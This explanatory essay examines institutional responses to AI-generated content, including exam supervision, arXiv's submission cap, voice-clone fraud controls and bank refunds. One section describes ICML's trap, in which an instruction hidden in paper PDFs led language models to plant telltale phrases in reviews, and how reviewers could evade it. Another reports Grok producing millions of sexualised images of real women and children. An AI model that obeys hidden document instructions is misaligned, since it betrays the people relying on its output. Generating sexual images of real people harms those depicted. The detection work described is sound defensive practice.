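CELT considers direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI. A supervised exam works equally well against new AI models because nobody has to recognise AI writing afterwards. It also prevents false accusations based on prose style.

A two-hour supervised exam doesn't show whether a student can spend six weeks researching a question and revising the answer, which is the reason for setting an essay. CELT also notes that paper-only tasks create barriers for some students and need exceptions for accessibility. In-class writing, which Vanderbilt suggested when it dropped the detector, has the same drawbacks on a smaller scale and takes up teaching time.

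Oral questioning can follow a normal essay, so students still do the research and revision, but it takes a lot of staff time. Five minutes on each of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers would take 6,250 hours, not counting the time to book rooms and keep records. Charles Knight, commenting under Aformeziem's post, called the problem economic and compared the takeaway essay to a mass-produced hamburger. Aformeziem agreed that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and 43% of English universities are forecasting deficits.

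Oral exams also produce wrong results, as the OIA cases suggest. Students forget what they wrote, panic, or struggle to explain in a second language what they had time to write carefully. Holding the viva soon after submission reduces forgetting, and questions about the essay's argument are fairer than questions about its phrasing.

A commenter on Do's article suggests auditing a sample of work. If a university gave a short oral check to a random 5% of papers, a student who handed in 40 over a degree would have an 87% chance of at least one check. The checks would probably miss a student who used AI once but catch one who relied on it throughout. Being called in would also carry no stigma, since it would happen to nearly everybody.

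Drafts and version histories are easier to provide, and students can offer them in their own defence. They help only if the panel gives them weight, which at first it didn't in the autistic student's case. CELT warns that if every student must submit them, the paperwork can distract from the work itself. Knight doubts that notes and documentation work at all, and a student could presumably have AI produce those too.

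Some Australian universities have stopped trying to police every essay. The University of Sydney, for example, divides assessment into secured tasks, where staff supervise students in person and control which tools they use, and open tasks, where students may use AI. The university uses the secured tasks to certify that graduates can do what the degree promises, and the open ones to help students learn, including how to use AI well.

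Allowing AI in essays while keeping supervised exams removes most of the need for detection. It also means honest students are no longer obeying a ban that others ignore. But it is hard to decide how much the essays should count. If they count for a lot, final marks partly reflect how well a student uses AI, and if they count for little, students may stop putting effort into them and the supervised exams end up deciding the degree.

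There is little measured evidence on how well these changes reduce misuse or improve learning. There is stronger evidence on what happens without them. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for teachers, describes a study at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted ChatGPT's exam answers alongside those of real students. The markers, who didn't know this, gave the ChatGPT answers grades as good as the students' or better, and almost never raised a concern.

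### Keeping a detector or removing it

Several people on both sides agree that a score alone should never prove misconduct. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says a result should start a conversation between teacher and student. Do, who runs an education technology company, thinks a score can justify a closer look if the university publishes the false-alarm rate it assumes. The University of Melbourne already requires additional evidence before staff report a student, according to Farrago, a student publication there. The students' union says that many allegations in the first wave, in 2023, rested on the Turnitin score alone, and that training and reforms in 2025 improved matters.

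The best argument for keeping a detector is that lecturers' instincts are worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions staff to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays staff thought were more likely AI-written, GPTZero had classed 32% as human. The programme used no detector when it chose its students, yet among similar applicants, each AI-written essay was associated with about a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission. Other differences between the applicants could explain part of that gap. But if staff were penalising essays that sounded like AI, some people who wrote their own were probably penalised too, with no score to contest or panel to appeal to.

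Critics of detectors often rely on old figures. Aformeziem, for example, cites the 61% false-alarm rate from 2023, far above the rate of the best current tools. A more lasting objection is that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate wrongly flags many students when it checks enough papers. Suppose that 12% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers were AI text, and that a detector missed 10% of it and wrongly flagged 0.5% of human work. It would correctly flag 8,100 papers and wrongly flag 330, so 96% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of the papers were AI text, about 65% of the flags would be right and 371 would be wrong. More cheating therefore makes each flag more reliable but barely reduces the number of innocent students flagged.

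The 8,100 correct flags also cause a problem. Staff need to prepare for a fair conversation, and half an hour on each of the 8,430 flags would take more than 4,200 hours. Pressed for time, they will be tempted to trust the score, and an innocent student then has to overcome a presumption of guilt that is right 96% of the time. Students seem aware of this risk. In a 2026 survey by Studiosity, which sells study support, and the pollster YouGov, 75% of students who use AI said they were stressed about false accusations, as did 81% of international students.

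On balance, the case for using detectors against individual students is weak, at least where a university can secure the assessments that matter. A university that still uses a detector should set the threshold using its own old essays, ignore "mixed" results, and recheck the miss rate whenever a major model comes out. It could also send examiners a mix of flagged and randomly chosen students without saying which are which. The examiners would then judge only the answers, and the university would learn how often its flags are wrong.

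Detectors are more useful for measuring trends across many applicants than for accusing individuals. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from about 1% of applicants to the master's programme before ChatGPT, 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. An error rate of about 1% hardly affects this trend, which the researchers could measure without accusing any applicant. After they shared their results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

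## arXiv: limiting volume instead of detecting AI

Nobody can supervise a researcher for the months it takes to produce a paper, the way a university can supervise students in an exam hall. arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, publishes research papers free of charge, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer experts first screen each submission and decline work that lacks originality or substance, but they don't referee it. AI has made papers much faster to write but no faster to moderate, so since October 2026 arXiv has limited how many each person may submit.

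### The surge and the cap

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the new limit, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two, so growth rose from about 10% a year to about 40%. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

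The surge in submissions varies by field. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints who opposes the limit, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. The newsletter writer paulgp found that growth in economics and neighbouring fields had sped up far less than talk of a deluge suggests.

Since 1 October, each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at once. The cap covers every field and every submitter, but the way arXiv counts leaves some room:

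- Only the person who submits a paper uses up a slot. Co-authors keep theirs.
- A rejected paper counts, because moderators have spent time on it. A paper that its author deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't.
- A paper that moderators hold into the next month doesn't count against that month.
- Revisions of an existing paper have their own limit, which is one a week after the fifth version.

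Moderators used to restrict unusually prolific submitters case by case. Boboris says this worked while there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, but that AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault (2026) quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers, so other people's work can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "salami" papers, which split one study into several.

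### Counting papers instead of judging them

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Even a perfect AI detector would therefore answer the wrong question, since it would flag a careful paper with declared AI help and pass a worthless one that somebody wrote by hand.

Enforcing a cap only requires counting the papers each account has submitted that month. A cap also keeps working when AI gets faster. Suppose 500 people each use AI to write 20 papers a month. A detector that misses 10% of them lets 1,000 through. If better tools let the same people write 200 papers each, the detector lets 10,000 through. With a cap of two papers each per month, they can submit 1,000 in either case, however convincing the papers are.

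That figure assumes that 500 people have 500 accounts. If each of them controls ten, they can submit 10,000 papers. A cap therefore depends on tying accounts to people instead of recognising AI text, and arXiv had begun to tighten that link in January 2026. An academic email address used to be enough for a new author to start submitting. According to Gault, new authors now need an endorsement from an established one. This makes extra accounts harder to get, but it doesn't prove identity, and a paper mill (a business that sells authorship of mass-produced papers) might find a willing endorser. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, now requires submitting authors to link an ORCID, a permanent ID number for researchers. An ORCID helps distinguish people with the same name, but anyone can register for one.

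The cap and the endorsement rule are part of a series of controls, none of which requires moderators to decide whether AI wrote a paper.

| Introduced | Rule | What moderators or staff have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science need prior peer review | The type of paper, and whether a journal or conference accepted it |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement | Whether an established author vouches for them |
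| May 2026 | One-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output | Whether the paper contains undeniable traces of it |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month | How many the account has sent |

Review articles were an early problem because a language model can summarise existing literature without doing any research. The Decoder reports that arXiv doesn't consider its restriction on them in computer science a new rule, because they were never an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. arXiv has left judging them to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time, and it may do the same in other fields.

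The ban comes closest to detection, but it targets carelessness. Economist Writing Every Day lists the kinds of "incontrovertible evidence" the ban requires, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover offer to revise its summary. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, so false alarms should be rare. The penalty applies to all listed authors, while the cap applies only to the submitter. Somebody still has to find the evidence, and one critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could do this at scale.

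### How conferences looked for AI-written reviews

Machine-learning conferences have a similar shortage of attention, and some of their reviewers have been handing the work to AI. ICML, one of the largest, went looking for them in 2026. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to accept Policy A. The organisers then set a trap:

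1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the Policy A reviews for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
4. A person inspected every match, to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction.

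*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Each submission has to nominate a reviewer in return for being reviewed, and 398 of the flagged people were nominated reviewers. As the harshest penalty, ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

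The evidence was much stronger than a detector score, because a person who writes a review unaided is very unlikely to use two phrases drawn at random from 170,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. If people had written all of the roughly 80,000 reviews, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 80 of them.

This certainty comes with a high miss rate. In tests, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove it, rewrite the output or paste in only part of the paper. The trick was also public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may have caught only the most careless users, so the 1% is a minimum. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, which nobody checked.

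ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, relied on disclosure in 2026. Authors and reviewers had to declare any use of a language model, and the organisers said they would reject papers with extensive undeclared use and penalise reviewers who broke the rules. An outside analysis estimated that AI had produced 21% of that year's reviews. That figure can't be compared directly with ICML's, because the two come from different methods and different rules. As with student essays, such estimates can show a trend but can't justify punishing an individual.

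arXiv couldn't easily copy ICML's trap. ICML controlled the document that reviewers were likely to feed to a chatbot, whereas arXiv receives only a finished paper. The trap also used up some of the attention it was meant to protect. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and the organisers warned that papers whose reviews they had deleted might need new reviewers.

Another ICML rule, which works more like a cap, requires anyone who submits four or more papers to serve as a reviewer or organiser, so people who use a lot of reviewing time have to contribute some. A preprint server could try something similar, although arXiv's moderators are approved specialists and many prolific submitters wouldn't qualify.

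### Who pays for the cap

The cap also limits honest, prolific authors. Avasthi cites a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. A moderator's mistaken rejection now also uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. She points out that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the cap beyond a promise to monitor and adjust it.

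Groups can get around the limit more easily than individuals by having different members submit. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Paper mills can also rotate submitters. The limit is therefore tightest for people who work alone, who might include those mass-producing papers with AI.

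Authors can still post thin papers under the cap if they spread them out. Two papers a month is 24 a year, and an author who splits one study into six papers can post them all within three months. The cap delays those six papers but doesn't reduce the number moderators see. arXiv hopes that authors with limited slots will send their strongest work, but it had no evidence of this when it introduced the cap.

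Avasthi would rather use AI to moderate. Genuine research leaves a trail of raw data, code and version histories, and software could check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data. Papers with such a trail would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. Unlike a cap, this would judge quality directly. But it is another check with unknown error rates, and it would suit laboratory work better than, say, a philosophical argument about physics. She thinks a convincing trail is hard to fake at scale, but faking one may get easier as AI systems improve at producing data and code.

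If a small share of authors causes most of the work, as Dietterich says, a limit that depends on a submitter's record would be fairer than a uniform one. arXiv could allow fewer papers from people whose submissions moderators decline more often. It already reserves the right to impose a stricter limit on particular authors. Moderators already decide which submissions to decline, so a graduated limit would take little extra work. However, new researchers would start with a lower limit.

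### Whether the cap reduces the load

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, or 1.1% more per day, since October is a day longer. October has set records before, so a comparison with October 2025 would be fairer. arXiv's public chart, *Monthly Submissions*, includes the count for that month.

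A record total doesn't show that the cap failed, because most submitters probably never reached it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people send one paper each in a month, 3,500 send two, and 500 send six, for a total of 40,000 papers. A cap of two stops 2,000 of them, or 5%, and two months of growth at the recent rate would replace those. But if papers from the 500 people who send six take moderators five times as long as the others, the same cap removes about 19% of the moderators' work.

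arXiv therefore has to measure the load on moderators directly. The simplest figure is the number of support tickets, which arXiv already counts. In September there were about 22 for every 100 submissions. Moderators' hours and the share of papers they decline would be better measures. arXiv could also look for signs that people are spreading submissions across co-authors or accounts.

| Measure | If heavy submitters send less | If they submit through other people |
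|---|---|---|
| Papers per submitting account | Falls | Falls |
| Number of accounts that submit | Follows its earlier trend | Jumps |
| Papers per named author, counting co-authors | Falls among the most prolific | Barely changes |
| Support tickets per 100 submissions | Falls | Barely changes |

Waiting times alone are a poor measure. In a sample of 63,847 arXiv papers from January 2015 to mid-2026, the time between submission and announcement showed no sustained rise, even though submissions rose sharply. Half of the papers in the artificial intelligence category appeared within one working day. Long waits were concentrated in a few categories such as Computers and Society, where a tenth of papers took 21 working days or more. The sample excludes rejected papers, which may take up the most moderator time, and it ends before the September record.

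arXiv could get a clearer answer from its own records by comparing two groups. One would be people who averaged more than two submissions a month in the first half of 2026, and the other would be people who averaged one or two. The cap barely affects the second group, so the change in moderators' time spent on their papers shows roughly what would have happened without it. If time spent on the first group's papers fell much further, and their co-authors didn't start submitting more, the cap is working. The groups should be based on several months, because someone who sent five papers in September would probably have sent fewer in October anyway.

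## Cloned voices: checks on calls and payments

arXiv can keep a paper waiting while moderators look at it. A phone call presses the listener to act before it ends, and a bank can rarely get money back once a customer has sent it. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned voice to tell thousands of Americans not to vote, and fraudsters used fake colleagues on a video call to take about US$25.6 million from an engineering firm. In both cases, ordinary checks on phone numbers or payments could have limited the harm without anyone recognising the fake.

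### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters began getting a recorded call in President Joe Biden's voice. It used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a consultant, later admitted responsibility. According to a commissioner's statement published by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, making the fake recording took an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150.

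The recipients' phones showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden in the same primary but had nothing to do with the calls. Displaying someone else's number is called spoofing, and the US has a signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, meant to expose it.

Since June 2021, US phone companies have had to use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks, with some exceptions. The company that first puts a call on the public network attaches to it a cryptographically signed record about the caller's number, which includes one of three attestation levels. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the result, along with other information, to block the call or warn the customer.

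| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, it can identify the customer, and it has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but it has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came in from abroad |

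The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains how the spoofed calls received an A-level attestation. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used the equipment of its sister company, Life Corp. Life passed calls to the phone company Lingo Telecom. Life reported 9,581 calls, and Lingo put 3,978 of them on the network, all with an A-level attestation.

Lingo hadn't issued the number on display and never checked whether Life had any right to use it. It gave an A to every call from Life on the strength of a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box certifying that it would have a verified link to the numbers it used. Lingo had earlier told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls that way inadvertently, and the FCC never established which explanation was right. It found the form inadequate in any case, because a company can't leave all the verification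 to the customer it is supposed to verify.

Lingo knew who its customer was but not whether the customer had the right to use the number, so the calls should have received a B rating at best. The FCC said the false A rating made the receiving phone companies less likely to block the calls or mark them as suspicious. The cryptography worked but the signed statement was wrong, as with the Nikon camera that signed a picture it hadn't taken.

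Even a correct A would not have shown whether the voice was cloned, because Kramer could have rented a number legitimately, received an A for it and played the same recording. An accurate signature leads investigators to a company that knows the caller's identity.

### Tracing the call and punishing the carrier

A phone industry group that traces illegal calls back through the companies that carried them identified Lingo as the entry point. Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told every other US phone company that it could legally refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't act within 48 hours. That threat may matter more than a fine, since a phone company is of little use to its customers if other networks won't take its calls.

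In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Shortly before, Lingo had disclosed that it gave A-level attestation to 13,235 calls from Life showing that phone number, more than three times its earlier count. The FCC did not have time to check the new figure and left it out of the calculation. Lingo settled in August for $1 million, or about $76 a call if the higher count is right.

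According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement also changed what Lingo must do before signing a call. Lingo may give a call an A only if Lingo issued the number to the caller. It must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and accept traffic only from companies with strong measures against robocalls. These terms bind only Lingo, but in its reasoning the FCC warns other carriers not to rely on a ticked box.

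Punishing Kramer, the person behind the calls, proved harder. The FCC proposed a separate $6 million fine for him, and New Hampshire charged him with felony voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Telecompetitor, a telecoms news site. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

None of this reached voters before the primary. Tracing and fines make it riskier for companies to carry the next such call, but they can't undo the effect on someone who has already stayed home.

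### The Arup video meeting

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside after a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and other staff. Police said the people on screen were fakes made from past video conferences, the trade magazine Construction Management reported.

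Over the next week the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about £20 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after raising the transaction with headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Police received a report on 29 January, after all 15 payments had been made, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

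Arup said the fraudsters had compromised none of its internal systems. They didn't need to, because an employee with authority to make payments made them. The company declined to give details during the police investigation, so it isn't clear which checks it had in place. Several common ones could have stopped the money:

1. **A call-back before the meeting.** The employee could have rung the finance chief on the number in the company directory. A request for secrecy discourages exactly this call, so a firm needs a rule that secrecy never cancels it.
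2. **A second approver before the first transfer.** A colleague would have had to approve the payment and confirm the request independently. If the colleague had simply joined the video meeting, the same fake faces would have been there to persuade both of them.
3. **A hold on payments to new accounts.** A delay does nothing by itself, but it gives somebody outside the conversation time to ask about the payment. The employee's question to headquarters exposed the fraud, and it would have done so just as well a week earlier.
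4. **A check between transfers.** The payments averaged about HK$13 million. If a review after the first one had exposed the fraud, Arup would have lost roughly a fifteenth of the total.

Business customers in the UK lost £75.6 million in 2025 to payments that fraudsters had tricked them into making, according to UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body. Arup's loss, over one week, was equal to more than a quarter of that sum.

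### How well people and software recognise cloned voices

Recent studies suggest that listening to the voices was a poor safeguard for the Arup employee. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker in roughly four out of five comparisons. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they spotted the fakes in only about 60% of cases.

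*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether people can tell real speech from fake. In an online listening game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements, each about a single clip that was equally likely to be real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Müller and Choong compared the results with those from a smaller version of the game from 2021.

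| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech that people recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech that people recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of the researchers' detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In 2026, people caught fakes about as often as in 2021 but wrongly doubted over a third of the genuine recordings. Müller and Choong see this as growing distrust of real speech. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the recordings, though, since some of the genuine clips used in 2026 came from a collection that didn't exist in 2021.

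Although the average for fakes was stable, people recognised 75.4% of clips from an older type of system as fake, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to get.

Unlike someone on the phone, the players knew that about half the clips were fake, could replay each one, and learned the answer after every round. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who played more than 15, though some of that rise may be because better players kept going. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that an earlier round of this research found older people easier to fool. Age made little difference in 2026, but few older people took part.

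Scam scripts may make the task harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), people and AI voices read the same openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but both versions included the same scripted "uh" and "um". With only 22 listeners and 16 clips, the exact percentage means little. The study also used stock AI voices rather than clones.

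It is unclear whether knowing a voice protects listeners from being fooled by a clone of it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends in detail, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and identified the clone in only 37% of cases. To an employee, the voice of a finance chief in another country is probably closer in familiarity to the professor's than to a partner's.

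Detection software does better on average, but Müller and Choong's detector was right on only 83.7% of clips from systems built like language models, a common design in current open-source speech software. They trained it partly on public data, which may have included clips from some of the systems in the test, and they warn that detectors perform poorly on systems missing from their training data.

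When cloned calls are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one in 100 calls in which a manager asks for an urgent payment is a clone. A listener with the 2026 error rates would suspect 36 of every 100 such calls, and only about 2% of those suspicions would be right. If a detector classified 94.5% of both real and fake voices correctly, about 15% of its alarms would be right. Employees who get six or seven alarms for every real fraud will probably start to ignore them.

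### Why a call-back works, and when it doesn't

It is better not to treat a voice as proof of identity. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can't assume a familiar voice or face is genuine without checking further. The simplest check is a call-back, such as the bookkeeper's call to the supplier about the new bank account. The employee hangs up and rings the person on the number in the company's own records.

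Calling back means the employee doesn't have to decide whether the first voice was real. A fraudster who controls the incoming call doesn't control the line the employee dials, so the real finance chief answers and rejects the request. Better cloning software doesn't weaken this check. A real manager whose connection sounds odd only has to confirm the request.

A call-back can still fail in several ways:

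- **The number comes from the fraudster.** The suspicious message may include a "direct line", or someone may have changed the number in the supplier file weeks earlier.
- **The fraudster controls the real number.** An attacker who persuades a phone company to move a person's number to a new SIM card will receive the call-back too.
- **The question is too vague.** A supplier who is really owed money will confirm that a payment is due. The caller has to read out the new account details and the amount.
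- **The right person is wrong.** A finance chief whom somebody else has deceived will confirm the request in good faith, and a dishonest one will confirm it in bad faith.
- **Nobody makes the call.** Staff may skip it because the request is urgent, the boss is travelling, or it feels rude to doubt a senior colleague whom they have just seen on screen.

A second approver covers some of these failures, but not if both people rely on the same phone list or the same forged email. The approver also needs to be able to refuse without being punished for the delay, or the second signature becomes a formality.

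Call-backs suit companies better than private individuals. Someone who gets a distressed call from a "daughter" can call the daughter's usual number. But many scams don't impersonate anyone the victim knows. Someone investing in a fake fund who calls the fund to check will reach the fraudsters.

Banks can help in those cases by slowing or questioning a payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes British banks that hold risky payments and have specialist staff talk to customers to "break the spell", as the industry calls it. Banks also compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. Stopping money before it leaves works much better than trying to recover it afterwards. In the first year of Britain's refund rule, the sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in eligible claims.

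### Britain's refund rule

Some fraudulent payments will pass every check, and someone has to bear the loss. British banks have to refund customers when criminals use a stolen card. For authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves, refunds used to depend on the bank. In 2023, members of a voluntary code returned 68% of what their customers lost, and other firms returned 17%.

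Since 7 October 2024, a customer's bank has had to refund eligible payments to fraudsters between UK accounts, normally within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half. The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so if a customer loses £10,000 and the full excess applies, the customer gets back £9,900 and each bank bears £4,950. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full and more than 95% of their value.

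The victim has to show only that somebody deceived them, not that a voice was fake, and the bank can settle the claim without a detector. The bank may refuse if the customer ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It doesn't cover larger companies, payments abroad, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or, usually, transfers between a customer's own accounts. Arup would have got nothing under it, and its loss was more than 200 times the ceiling. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country with such a requirement, according to *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026).

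The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months. Payment firms judged about 301,500 of these eligible, and banks had returned 88% of the money in those claims. The share is lower if it includes frauds that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that customers got back 65% of all the money lost to domestic scams, up from 54%. The rate at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

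### Does liability make banks careful or customers careless?

The main argument for the rule is that banks prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it. The biggest change was for receiving banks, which hold the accounts fraudsters use to collect money. They are well placed to spot these accounts, but before the rule they generally paid nothing towards refunds.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to test this. It counted scams by payment date and found that their value fell by about 21% in the first year, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. One firm that hadn't belonged to the voluntary code said the new costs had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then built new fraud-detection models and started holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

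Fraud rates also fell most at the firms facing the highest new costs. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. This fits the argument, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have more typical rates in the next anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

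UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disagrees. It replied that refunds were "not stopping fraud", and its own figures show losses rising by 19% in 2025. Much of the gap comes from differences in counting. UK Finance dates each case by when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report one, so many of its 2025 cases probably predate the rule. Its total also includes large businesses and payments abroad.

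However, late reports are becoming a weaker explanation. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's latest figures: losses to authorised payment fraud rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, and cases by 25%. Payments reported at most 18 months late in that period would date back only to the second half of 2024, when the rule was about to start or already in force. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, such as paying for goods that never arrive, which victims usually notice quickly. The early fall may therefore have been temporary, or the growth may be in payments the rule doesn't cover. Repeating Frontier's count with 2026 data would help to settle this.

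Critics of compulsory refunds also worry that customers who know they will get their money back will be less careful about checking strange requests. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator takes this as a sign that customers haven't become much less cautious. This is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that the test of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless.

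A better reason to doubt the objection is that few people knew about the rule. Only 24% of consumers were aware of it in a January 2025 survey, and someone who has never heard of the refund can't be relying on it. This could change as awareness spreads. The excess gives customers some reason to be careful, particularly when the loss is small. Purchase scams cost victims an average of about £690 in the first half of 2026, so a £100 excess would be about a seventh of the average loss.

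False claims are the other worry, since two people could stage a scam and split the refund. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, because they had shown that the customer was lying. A few banks suspect that such claims have risen but say they can't prove it, so the confirmed cases are a minimum, as they were for reviewers whom ICML caught using AI. But the total paid in refunds hasn't risen, because the fall in fraud offset the rise in the share refunded, so false claims can't yet be costing banks much more than before.

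Fraudsters changing their methods may be a bigger problem than dishonest customers. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. Frontier put the banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. If the rule caused all of the increase in payments abroad, and if scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably better, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

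Banks also argue that they are paying for failures elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to do more to prevent fraud and to contribute to the cost. The reason for making receiving banks pay half also applies to these companies, which can remove a fake advert or block a spoofed call before the victim reaches the bank. Dividing the bill would be harder, though. The receiving bank can be identified from the transfer, but a victim may have seen an advert on one platform, talked to the fraudster on another and paid during a phone call.

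## Sexual deepfakes: removal whatever the origin

Once people have seen a sexual picture of someone, a platform can't undo that the way a bank can refund a fraud victim. Proving that AI made the picture does little for the person in it, since strangers can still look at a realistic image of them naked and pass it on. Taking the picture down and keeping it down helps more, and platforms can do that without knowing where it came from.

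### Grok on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

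The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, with help from AI, classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts this at 190 a minute and adds that an estimated 23,000 showed children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Some of the sexualised images may have shown people who don't exist or who had consented.

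Users of X knew that AI had made these pictures, because Grok's own account posted them. The company behind the model also owned the platform, so it didn't need a detector. In a test in September 2026, Grok's output carried signed metadata. The January pictures would have been just as humiliating with that metadata, or with the marks that European law now requires.

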